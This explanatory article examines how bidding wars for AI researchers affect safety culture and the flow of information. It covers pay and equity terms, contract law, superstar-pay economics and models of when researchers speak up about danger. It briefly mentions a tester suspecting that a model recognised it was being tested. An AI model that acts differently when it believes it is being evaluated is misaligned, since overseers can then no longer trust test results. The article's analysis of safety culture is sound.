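# How bidding wars for AI researchers affect safety culture and the flow of information

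## The market for AI researchers and the terms on which they are hired

In a bidding war for AI researchers, several employers raise their offers against each other for the same few people. The main bidders are the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Microsoft also bids, as do start-ups founded by former employees of these companies. Companies believe that very few people can train and improve such models, so top researchers earn millions of dollars a year, and a few have contracts worth more than $100 million, according to press reports. These researchers are often the first who could notice that a model is dangerous. When they change jobs, they also take with them much of what their old employer has learned, including about safety. Their pay and contracts may therefore affect how carefully companies build AI, though people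 disagree about the direction and size of the effect.

### How the bidding rose

Poaching, which means hiring a competitor's employees and doesn't imply anything illegal, was already expensive before Meta began doing it in earnest. When OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI made counter-offers to employees who might have followed him. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) relayed a Reuters account of retention bonuses above $2 million, plus equity increases of $20 million or more. Retention bonuses reward employees for staying, and those who leave early usually forfeit or repay them.

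In June 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new "superintelligence" group. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, to bring over that company's head, Alexandr Wang, and some of his team. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, it also agreed to acquire NFDG, the venture capital firm of Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, before hiring the two men. Gross had been chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Deals like the one with Scale AI let a company hire a founder and key staff without buying the whole firm. Microsoft and Google had made similar deals in 2024. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI that March, and in August Google licensed the technology of Character.AI and rehired one of its founders, Noam Shazeer.

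Meta's offers to individuals caused more of a stir, but their size is disputed. Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on a podcast that Meta was offering many of his staff "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta that month, called the story of his own $100 million "fake news". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, accused Altman of dishonesty and said that Altman was countering Meta's offers, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. Bosworth told employees, "Look, you guys, the market's hot. It's not that hot," according to TechCrunch's *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*.

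Bosworth told staff that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million, but as total compensation rather than as a signing bonus. In *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, Siegler quotes a WIRED report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and at least ten such offers to people at OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a $200 million multiyear contract for the engineer who had led Apple's AI models team. By comparison, median pay for the chief executive of an S&P company was $17.1 million in 2024, and most of Meta's named officers had been earning between $20 million and $24 million a year.

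None of these sums comes from a published contract, and Altman and Bosworth both had reasons to slant their accounts. Siegler suggests that a huge number, true or not, can be used against the company supposedly paying it, because its existing staff learn how much less they earn. The claim about signing bonuses rests on Altman's word. There is better support for multiyear packages worth $100 million or more for a small number of people, because Bosworth's partial concession fits what several newsrooms reported separately. Meta clearly did recruit people. Sternlicht (2025) noted at the end of June, in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, that Altman's claim that Meta had failed looked at least partly wrong, and by August at least seven OpenAI employees had left.

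Anthropic declined to match Meta's offers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports Amodei's explanation that the company assigns each candidate to a pay level, does not negotiate the level, and would not break this rule for people just because Meta had picked them. He also said that many of his staff had turned Meta down. Loyalty may have been one reason, but staying was hardly a financial sacrifice. The article put Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion, and its stock market listing fifteen months later valued it at about 24 times as much.

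By the summer of 2026, researchers were leaving labs across the industry. In June Google lost Shazeer, co-lead of its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and within a day it lost John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three others to found a start-up. Lilian Weng quit Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded with OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* notes that she was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Several of Meta's expensive recruits had also left by then,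 some for OpenAI.

Money does not account for all of these moves. Weng said that being a co-founder was damaging her health. Others told Axios that they cared about computing power and influence over what a company builds. But some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing, and some feared that AI would soon automate their work and wanted to sell their skills while the price was high. According to an unnamed source cited by Axios, Amodei worried that people were now joining for the money. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* describes how people mocked this worry because Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab.

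China has its own, smaller bidding war. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model-building team in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. Recruiters say an offer below 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) no longer tempts a senior researcher at DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange at $83 each. Its employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price (here $2.91 on average), and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. These figures come from company filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At the offer price, each option was worth about $80, and the options and awards together were worth nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars.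 *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

Wealth varies widely around that average. Hill.com estimates that up to 2,800 people have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million, while CNBC counted at least 400 above $100 million. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) puts about 96 percent of the workforce above $1 million. All of these are estimates of paper wealth, and Cameron's totals do not separate the shares that employees already own from those they would lose by leaving, which is the distinction that matters most for how the money affects behaviour.

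### How often people move

The most quoted figures on mobility come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. Among people each company had hired at least two years earlier, it counted how many were still there at the end of their second year. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Zeki Data, a British firm whose analysis Nolan obtained in August 2026, instead measured the number of hires per departure among 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies.

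| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind's ratio was about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left the company in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

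These numbers are less reliable than they appear. SignalFire relies on what people write about themselves on LinkedIn, and its retention figures cover 2023 and 2024, before Meta's campaign, so they do not capture its effects. A young company that is hiring fast will also draw more people from a large, older one than it sends back, regardless of which is the better employer, and SignalFire concedes that it expected some of the imbalance. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that the AI start-ups are too small and too new for anyone to judge their retention well.

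The two firms' figures also conflict. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them, while Zeki puts Anthropic's ratio at 22. Different job categories probably explain part of the gap, but it is far too wide to treat either number as a measurement of how many researchers Anthropic loses. SignalFire (2026) turned to the shape of organisations and published no new retention rates for the labs. Neither firm reports separate figures for safety researchers, who matter most here. The data support little more than a rough ranking, in which Anthropic gains staff from its rivals.

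### What is in a pay package

Suppose a researcher joins a private AI company on a salary of $500,000, with a $1 million signing bonus and shares worth $16 million on the day she starts. (The numbers are invented.) She must repay the bonus if she leaves within a year. The shares vest, or become hers, gradually over four years, with a one-year cliff, so she owns none of them until her first anniversary.

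If she resigns after eleven months, she keeps about $458,000 in salary, repays the bonus and gets no shares. If she stays one more month, a quarter of the shares, worth $4 million, vest at once. After that, a forty-eighth of the grant, about $333,000, vests each month. At the end of her second year she owns $8 million in shares and has another $8 million unvested, which she loses if she leaves. Dismissal usually has the same effect.

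If the share price triples over those two years, her vested shares are worth $24 million, and so are her unvested ones. Leaving would now cost her three times as much, although the company has promised her nothing new. A rival can offset this by offering her $24 million of its own equity. That offer is her outside option, the best alternative she could take if her present job ended. A bidding war therefore raises the amount she would lose by leaving, but it also produces employers willing to compensate her for it.

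Employees cannot freely sell even their vested shares. While a company is private, they need a buyer and usually the company's consent, and many companies arrange occasional sales to investors. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings this way before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. After a listing, a "lock-up" commonly bars insiders from selling for several months. Anthropic's was looser, allowing employees other than the founders to sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading. Another 35 percent becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings. On those terms, the researcher with $24 million in vested shares could sell $2.4 million worth on the first day and another $8.4 million worth some months later. Until then, most of her wealth still depends on her employer's reputation,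 and would even if she had resigned.

Shares given to employees can carry little voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, and its holders can vote only on certain limited matters.

### What the contract forbids

Money and contracts give researchers reasons to stay or to keep quiet. How much a contract matters depends a good deal on where the researcher works.

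A non-compete bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such terms since the nineteenth century, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has applied the rule regardless of where the employee signed the contract. In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, courts enforce a non-compete if the employer can show that it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than is reasonable. According to Nolan, DeepMind holds some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months and pays their normal salaries while they do no work.

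British employers can get a similar result through a long notice period. An employee who has resigned stays on the payroll but away from the office, an arrangement called garden leave. What she knows becomes outdated while she waits, and the models she worked on may be a generation old by the time she can join a rival. Most American employees can leave at once, so a researcher in San Francisco may start at a rival the following Monday.

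Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law also bind employees in both places. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from disclosing the company's private information, during the job and after it. Trade-secret law applies even without such an agreement. It protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, which at an AI company might include the mix of data in a training run. An employee may take her general skill to a new job but not the secrets, though the two are often hard to tell apart. California's courts will not bar her from a job merely because she would find it hard to avoid using the secrets she knows.

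Companies can also sue each other. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued the company, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

A non-disparagement term covers criticism as well as secrets. Someone who has signed one may not speak ill of a current or former employer, even if everything she says is true and already public. Employers often ask departing employees to sign one in exchange for severance pay. California and the United Kingdom both limit how far any of these terms can stop a person from reporting unlawful conduct.

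### Three questions about safety

Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger. Suppose that on the evening before a release, an engineer finds that her colleagues ran a safety test on the wrong version of a model. In a good safety culture, she reports the mistake, and her manager delays the release and does not hold the report against her.

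Safety know-how is practical knowledge of how to test, train, monitor and secure AI systems so that they do less harm. A company can write down and publish procedures, such as one for checking whether a model will still refuse to help with a weapon after someone has tampered with it. Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down. For example, an experienced tester may read a few transcripts and suspect that the model recognised it was being tested, well before she could explain why to a newcomer.

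The bidding war could affect all of this in three ways. First, it could change how willing employees are to speak up. An employee who sees a danger can object inside the company or in public (voice), or leave, with or without giving the reason (exit). A large pay package might make her more cautious, because she has unvested equity to lose, or bolder, because she is already rich and other companies want to hire her.

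Another question is whether companies that expect to lose staff to rivals publish less, and tell their own employees less, than they otherwise would. The last question is how know-how spreads when researchers change employers. A researcher who moves may bring good safety practice to a company that lacked it. Economists would call this a spillover, because one firm paid for the knowledge and another benefits. Her departure may also leave her old team unable to do the work.

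## Why a few researchers command such pay

How bidding wars affect safety culture and the flow of information depends partly on what a company is paying for when it hires a researcher. Economists have long studied very high pay among performers, athletes and chief executives. Most of the theory and evidence in this section comes from that work and from finance, and it applies to AI researchers only by analogy.

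### Small differences in talent, large differences in pay

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives the standard explanation, which requires two conditions. First, one person's work must be able to reach a very large market at little extra cost, as a recording does. Second, lesser talent must be a poor substitute, just as three mediocre recordings of a sonata are a poor substitute for the best one. Most buyers then choose the best performer, so someone slightly better than the rest can earn many times as much.

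AI training fits the condition about scale well, because a better training method costs about the same to find whether the company uses it on a small model or on its largest, but saves far more on the largest. Substitution is harder to judge. Autor (2026) teaches in *Superstars & Mediocrities* that in some jobs employers cannot combine many workers into one "super-worker". In much of engineering they can. Ten engineers who each remove 0.1 percent of the waste in a training run save as much as one who removes 1 percent. But somebody also has to choose which of two designs gets the whole budget, and ten people with mediocre judgment probably can't replace one with good judgment. If Rosen is right, the extreme pay should go to people who make that kind of choice.

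Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on training, and one researcher can make that spending 1 percent more efficient than the next-best candidate could. Hiring her instead saves $100 million, so the company gains as long as it pays her less than $100 million more than it would pay the other candidate. How much of the $100 million she gets depends on who else wants to hire her.

| Situation | Training budgets of the bidders | Her edge over the next-best candidate | Her premium over that candidate's pay |
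|---|---|---|---|
| One bidder | $10 billion | 1% | Between $0 and $100 million |
| Two equal bidders | $10 billion each | 1% | $100 million |
| Six equal bidders | $10 billion each | 1% | $100 million |
| One large and one small bidder | $10 billion and $2 billion | 1% | Just over $20 million |
| Two equal bidders with bigger budgets | $50 billion each | 1% | $500 million |
| Two equal bidders, smaller edge | $10 billion each | 0.1% | $10 million |

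A top researcher's pay rises in proportion to companies' budgets and to the talent gap between her and the next-best researcher, but not to the number of bidders. With a single bidder, she has no rival offer, and her premium depends on how well she bargains. A second bidder pushes her pay up to the point where the company with less to gain drops out. Four more bidders of the same size then change nothing. Additional bidders would matter if there were several equally good researchers. Two companies that each want one of two equal stars have no reason to bid against each other, but a third company starts a bidding war for both.

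Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended his offers in July 2025 by saying that researchers' pay was "actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres, according to The Information's *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals*. Siegler quotes him as saying that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do "whatever it takes" to get the top 50 or 70 researchers. Seventy people at $100 million each would cost $7 billion, about 2 percent of a $300 billion budget, so Meta can afford them. Whether they are worth it depends on how much better they are than other researchers, which outsiders can't check and Meta could only guess at before it hired them.

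### The assignment model

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), worked out what happens when many firms of different sizes bid for many people of different talent. Their subject was chief executives. In their model each firm hires one manager, whose talent raises the firm's value by some percentage, so the same talent is worth more dollars at a larger firm. The largest firm therefore outbids the rest for the best manager, the second-largest gets the second-best, and so on down the ranking. Each firm stops bidding at the point where a slightly better manager would cost as much extra as she would add. Summing those small steps from the bottom of the ranking upwards gives the pay of the manager at rank n:

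w(n) = D × S(r)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

- w(n) is the manager's pay, and S(n) is the size of her firm, which Gabaix and Landier measure by the market value of its debt and shares.
- S(r) is the size of a reference firm, the 250th largest. It stands for the general level of demand for managers.
- D is a constant. It is larger when talent has more effect on a firm's value and when managers near the reference rank differ more in talent.
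- α describes how unequal firms are in size.
- γ describes how fast a manager's effect grows with the size of her firm.
- β describes how talent varies near the top. When β is low, the very best stand further above the people just below them.

Gabaix and Landier estimate from American data that α and γ are about 1 and β is about two-thirds, which makes the exponent one-third on the firm's own size and two-thirds on the reference firm's size. If one firm doubles in size while the others stay the same, its manager's pay rises by about 26 percent. If all firms double, every manager's pay doubles. A manager's pay therefore depends heavily on how rich the other bidders are.

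The talent gaps behind these differences are tiny. If the 250th-largest firm could borrow the best chief executive in the country for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016 percent. Yet the best chief executive earns over 500 percent more than the one at rank 250. Gabaix and Landier also point out that if a firm worth $25 billion declines to pay an extra $25 million for a better chief executive, it must expect her to add less than 0.1 percent to its value.

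Gabaix and Landier also asked how far a few generous bidders can raise pay for all chief executives. In their model, if 10 percent of firms want to pay twice as much as similar firms do, all pay roughly doubles, but if 10 percent want to pay half as much, all pay falls by only 9 percent. A new industry hiring from the same pool also raises pay, and one as large as the existing market would double it. They wrote that these results should be tested against data. If anything similar holds for AI researchers, one aggressive company could raise pay at companies that never wanted to join in.

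The equation fits pay at the thousand largest American firms between 1992 and 2004 fairly well, but it fails for 1936 to 1970, when executive pay hardly moved. Gabaix and Landier suggest, as one of several possible reasons, that companies in those years may have trained their own leaders instead of poaching them. AI companies do poach, so the later period is probably the better comparison. The 0.016 percent figure should not be applied to AI researchers, because one who finds a better training method might well make a bigger difference than replacing one chief executive with another.

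### Rare talent or untested talent

High pay doesn't prove that ability is rare. Writing about the arts in *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) disputes Rosen's premise and argues that stars are often no more talented than people who are far less successful. In his theory, audiences follow a star partly because they enjoy following someone others also follow. A famous researcher may likewise be worth a lot to a company because her name attracts colleagues and investors. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that small differences in quality may not always produce large differences in earnings.

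Terviö (2009) argues in *Superstars and Mediocrities* that companies overbid for proven people because trying out new ones isn't profitable. This explanation seems especially relevant to markets like this one, where companies imitate each other.

 

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proven researcher adds $12 million a year. An untested one has a one-in-ten chance of adding $100 million a year and otherwise adds nothing, so her expected value in the first year is $10 million. At equal pay, a company prefers the proven researcher. Over two years, however, the industry would do better to try the newcomer, keep her if she turned out to be brilliant, and otherwise go back to the proven researcher. That plan yields an average of $30.8 million, compared with $24 million from employing the proven researcher for both years.

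Once a newcomer succeeds, everyone knows it, and rivals bid her pay up to what she is worth, so the company that ran the trial can't profit by paying her less. She can't fund the trial herself, because the computing power may cost a fortune. Companies therefore keep bidding for the people who have already had their chance, and too few others get one. Axios similarly warns that labs may end up "paying repeatedly to recruit or retain the same small circle of people".

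Terviö's argument only partly fits AI. He assumes that workers can't commit to staying, but unvested equity gives many researchers a reason to stay unless a rival compensates them for losing it. Companies can also test newcomers cheaply on small models. His argument is strongest for the largest training projects, because those tests may reveal little about who can run them.

### Three things a bidder may be buying

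Besides a researcher's ability, a bidder may want her knowledge of a rival's methods, or may want the rival to lose her. One hire can serve all three purposes, and no company publishes how much of the pay is for each. The breakdown matters because each purpose gives the researcher's current employer a different reason to keep secrets.

A researcher's ability would be worth just as much if her employer had published all its methods, so keeping the methods secret does little to stop a rival from bidding for that ability. Withholding the names of those who did the work might help, since a paper that credits individuals gives rivals a list of people to approach.

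Knowledge of methods is valuable only while the methods are secret, and it goes out of date. Much of it concerns failures, and a researcher who remembers that an expensive approach didn't work can spare her new employer the same mistake without taking any documents. An employer worried about this has reason to publish less and to tell each employee only what her own task requires. DeepMind has paid some researchers to wait out non-competes of up to a year. This makes more sense if it fears losing their knowledge rather than their ability, since they would still have their ability after the wait. It would also make sense if DeepMind simply wanted to keep good people from rivals for as long as it could.

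The harm to the rival can be large as well. Departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain, as Axios notes. A bidder benefits from this only if it competes closely with the company that loses the researcher. Among fifty similar companies, damage to one mostly helps the other forty-eight, but among four the bidder keeps a good share of the benefit. The natural defence is to make each researcher easier to replace by writing things down and having several people learn each job. That conflicts with limiting how many people know things, which is the defence against leaks. A company that fears both departures and leaks has to choose how much of each risk to accept, and the choice affects safety know-how too.

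### Does a star's performance move with her?

Employers who bid for a researcher assume that the researcher will do equally good work after moving. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) tested that assumption on 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Analysts suited the test because they usually kept the same city, industry and clients when they changed banks. The study measured performance by an annual magazine poll in which professional investors ranked the analysts.

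In the year after a move, 46 percent of the star analysts did poorly. Their performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. About 36 percent of them left again within three years. When a bank announced that it had hired one, its share price fell by an average of 0.74 percent.

In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found that performance declined most among analysts who moved alone or to less capable firms. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Analysts who brought colleagues with them, or who moved to more capable firms, showed no significant decline.

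There are reasons for caution even before applying this to AI. Investors' votes partly reflect a bank's sales force and reputation, so an analyst who changes banks could lose votes without getting worse at analysis. Stars also choose when to move. An analyst who expects her performance to decline soon has good reason to move while she can still get a high salary, and the decline would then look like an effect of the move.

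If the analogy holds, a researcher who moves between two frontier companies should find similar computing power and tools, and lose perhaps a year or two of her best work, which is a long time in AI. One who joins a small start-up should lose more. The analogy also suggests that companies will prefer to hire groups. Some of Meta's recruiting fits this pattern, including the deal that brought Wang and part of his team from Scale AI.

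Hiring a group doesn't always work. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people with him to County NatWest, but most of them left within two years, according to Groysberg and colleagues. But a group that stays together brings more of its old employer's methods than one researcher would, and its departure does that employer more harm. Companies that expect rivals to hire whole teams therefore have more reason to restrict what each team knows.

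### The fear that high pay will not last

Some researchers change jobs now because they fear automation, and others in the technology industry also worry about their future earnings. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even very successful engineers often ask her what happens if their luck changes.

Automation could raise or lower top researchers' pay. If AI systems gave every company good research judgment, a top researcher's advantage would shrink, and so would her pay premium. But she could earn more if she directed hundreds of AI agents, because her decisions would affect more spending. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put all researchers out of work, though he expects their jobs to change radically.

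The fear can affect behaviour whether or not it is justified. Take a researcher who earns $5 million a year and has $20 million in unvested equity. The equity equals a fifth of her future salary if she expects to earn that much for twenty more years, but exceeds it if she expects only three. Expecting only three gives her a strong reason to sell her skills now, to ask for cash or faster vesting, and to avoid anything that might get her dismissed before the shares vest.

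## Two views on whether high pay silences researchers

People disagree about whether high pay makes researchers more or less willing to speak up when they notice a danger. Some argue that researchers whose wealth depends on their employer will keep quiet to protect it. Others argue that a researcher whom every company wants can object without fear, and that managers will listen because they need to keep her. Both views rest mainly on reasoning about incentives, illustrated by a few AI cases.

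What a researcher risks depends on how she acts. An internal objection goes to a manager, a safety team or the board, and stays inside the company. In a public disclosure, she tells a journalist or posts what she knows. A report to a regulator falls in between. She can also resign, with or without giving her reasons. She can combine these choices. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit and voice* (2008) that exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) are not mutually exclusive.

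### How pay could buy silence

The researcher whose shares tripled in price in her first two years owns $24 million in vested shares, and another $24 million will vest over the next two years, at $1 million a month. If the company dismisses her, she loses whatever has not yet vested. Even if nobody threatens her, she has a reason to put off raising a concern, because another $1 million will vest if she waits a month, and the same will be true next month.

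Her vested shares also give her a reason to keep quiet, because news of a safety failure could lower their price. She still has that reason after she resigns, when the company can no longer fire her. Her colleagues would lose money too. By Fore's figures, a 1 percent fall from Anthropic's offer price would cost its employees more than $2 billion in total. A researcher who expects to cause such a loss may fear her colleagues' reaction more than her manager's.

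The third argument is that highly paid people may come to see the company's success as their own, and so, without any calculation, read an ambiguous test result as probably harmless. Such a researcher sincerely believes there is little to report, so she isn't hiding anything. A rival's offer wouldn't change this, since the rival would also pay her in shares in an AI company.

The best-known statement by people who felt silenced is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed it, 11 of them from OpenAI, and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and need not tell the public what they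 know. They wrote that employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns to anyone except the company. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws help little because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

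- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let employees raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

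The first principle concerns shares that employees supposedly already own. Weeks earlier, the public had learned of OpenAI's exit agreements. The American lawmakers Warren and Trahan said that under these agreements, departing employees who criticised the company would lose all their vested equity. TechRepublic noted that this equity could be worth far more than their salaries.

Of the five signatories who still worked at a frontier company, the four at OpenAI stayed anonymous and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. This fits the view that employees with more to lose are more afraid, though people also hide their names to keep their colleagues' trust. The letter blames confidentiality terms and fear of retaliation for employees' silence. It doesn't claim that high pay in itself silences anyone, and it never mentions unvested equity or identification with the company, so it doesn't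 support all of the first view.

### How scarcity could protect dissent

An employer can frighten an employee only with the loss of something she can't easily get elsewhere. Frye (2020), in *The Ethics of Noncompete Clauses*, discusses the objection that non-competes expose an employee to her employer's arbitrary power, because losing her job harms her much more if she can't work for a competitor. Frye, who gives non-competes a qualified defence, replies that the danger varies from person to person, and that employees with significant assets are partly protected. By this reasoning, a rich researcher in California with four companies bidding for her has about as little to fear from a manager as any employee could.

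Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the talent wars have already given top researchers "enormous leverage over their employers". Some have favourable vesting schedules and loose rules about what they may post online. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers, and it has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

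It is hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions ultimately come from what it sees in its own technology. Other sources said executives were also adapting to a political backlash. Even if the researchers did change the company's position, their scarcity may have mattered more than their pay.

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why managers might listen. When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave or complain. Hirschman wrote that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave.

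He later decided that he had been too timid in recommending voice. A follow-up essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), which first appeared in 1974, points out that complaining usually takes time and effort, so people hope someone else will do it. But when the public interest is at stake, some people find speaking up rewarding in itself. Buyers go elsewhere if they find a car ugly, for example, but complain if it is unsafe. Complaints are also especially useful when nobody yet knows how to do a job well, because they contain detail that a silent departure lacks. Parents demanded day care for small children, for example, before anyone really knew how to provide it. Making frontier models safe seems to be a similar problem.

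Political scientists have since expressed the theory mathematically. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaving is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by changing policy. Speaking is also costly, but it gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. For example, if losing a researcher would cost her company $100 million and delaying a release, as she demands, would cost $30 million, the company is $70 million better off delaying the release and keeping her. If the delay would cost $150 million, the company would do better to let her go.

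The company could instead pay her more. If she would also stay for a retention grant of $20 million, the cheapest option is to give her the grant and release the model on time. Her threat to leave makes the model safer only if she won't take money instead. If she does take it, she will have another $20 million of unvested equity to lose the next time she wants to object.

### A rule for deciding whether to speak

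A simple rule can express both views. The researcher speaks if

G > q × (L − R) + F

- G is the expected good from speaking, in dollars. It equals the chance that speaking gets the problem fixed, multiplied by the most she would pay out of her own pocket to be certain of a fix.
- q is the chance that the company dismisses her for speaking.
- L is what she would lose if it did, mainly her unvested equity.
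- R is how much of that loss she expects a rival to replace, allowing for the chance that no rival makes an offer.
- F is the amount by which she expects her speaking to reduce the value of the shares she already owns.

The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the researcher has found a serious flaw and would pay $10 million to be sure that the company fixed it. She thinks public disclosure has a 20 percent chance of getting the flaw fixed, so G is $2 million. She also thinks disclosure has a 20 percent chance of getting her fired, and she expects it to lower the share price by 2 percent.

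| | A rival makes good her lost equity | No rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good, G | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of dismissal, q | 20% | 20% |
| Loss if dismissed, L | $24 million | $24 million |
| Replaced by a rival, R | $24 million | $0 |
| Expected loss from dismissal, q × (L − R) | $0 | $4.8 million |
| Fall in value of vested shares, F | $0.48 million | $0.48 million |
| Total expected cost | $0.48 million | $5.28 million |
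| What she does | Speaks | Stays silent |

She changes her mind when R reaches $16.4 million. If a rival would either replace everything or make no offer, she needs to be about 68 percent sure of getting the offer.

A bidding war could fail to protect her if either of two facts in the first case changed. If the company can also cancel her vested shares, L doubles to $48 million. A rival that replaces only her unvested shares then leaves her with an expected cost of more than $5 million, and she stays silent, which is why the letter's first principle matters. If instead two years of working among optimists have persuaded her that the flaw is only a fifth as serious, G falls to $400,000, and she stays silent even though a rival would replace every dollar.

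The rule leaves a lot out. It ignores the fall in value of her unvested shares if she keeps her job, and it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. Many people would also see reporting a serious danger as a duty and wouldn't put a price on it. But the rule helps show where the two views differ. Someone who holds the first view expects R to be small and F to matter, while someone who holds the second expects R to be nearly as large as L.

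### Whether rivals will hire a known critic

A researcher who has criticised her employer is as able as she was before, and a competitor may not mind that she embarrassed its rival. It may even hope to look more responsible by hiring her. But it could reasonably expect her next complaint to be about itself, and this worry is greater if she disclosed confidential information than if she only gave an opinion.

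The small number of bidders makes this more serious. Suppose six companies want her, and each has a 30 percent chance of still wanting her after her disclosure. If they decide independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will make an offer. But a single bidder need not replace her equity, because she has no competing offer. Unless a lone bidder is generous, she depends on at least two companies still wanting her. The chance of that is 58 percent, which is below the 68 percent she needs. If the companies share a worry about leaks, their decisions won't be independent, and her chances could be much worse.

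She could try to get the offer first and speak afterwards. That may work once, but the new shares will be unvested too, probably with a one-year cliff. If she finds a danger at her new employer, she will again have $24 million to lose and need a rival to replace it. A non-compete like DeepMind's makes switching harder, because the rival has to wait up to a year for her. Frye points out that pay during such a wait reduces the loss, though a salary is small compared with equity on this scale.

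### Whether rich people still respond to money

The second view assumes that someone with $100 million can afford to risk speaking out. This view has some merit. Two researchers might each stand to lose $24 million by speaking out, one with $1 million in other wealth and the other with $100 million. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction, as economists often assume, the loss would hurt the poorer researcher about fifteen times as much.

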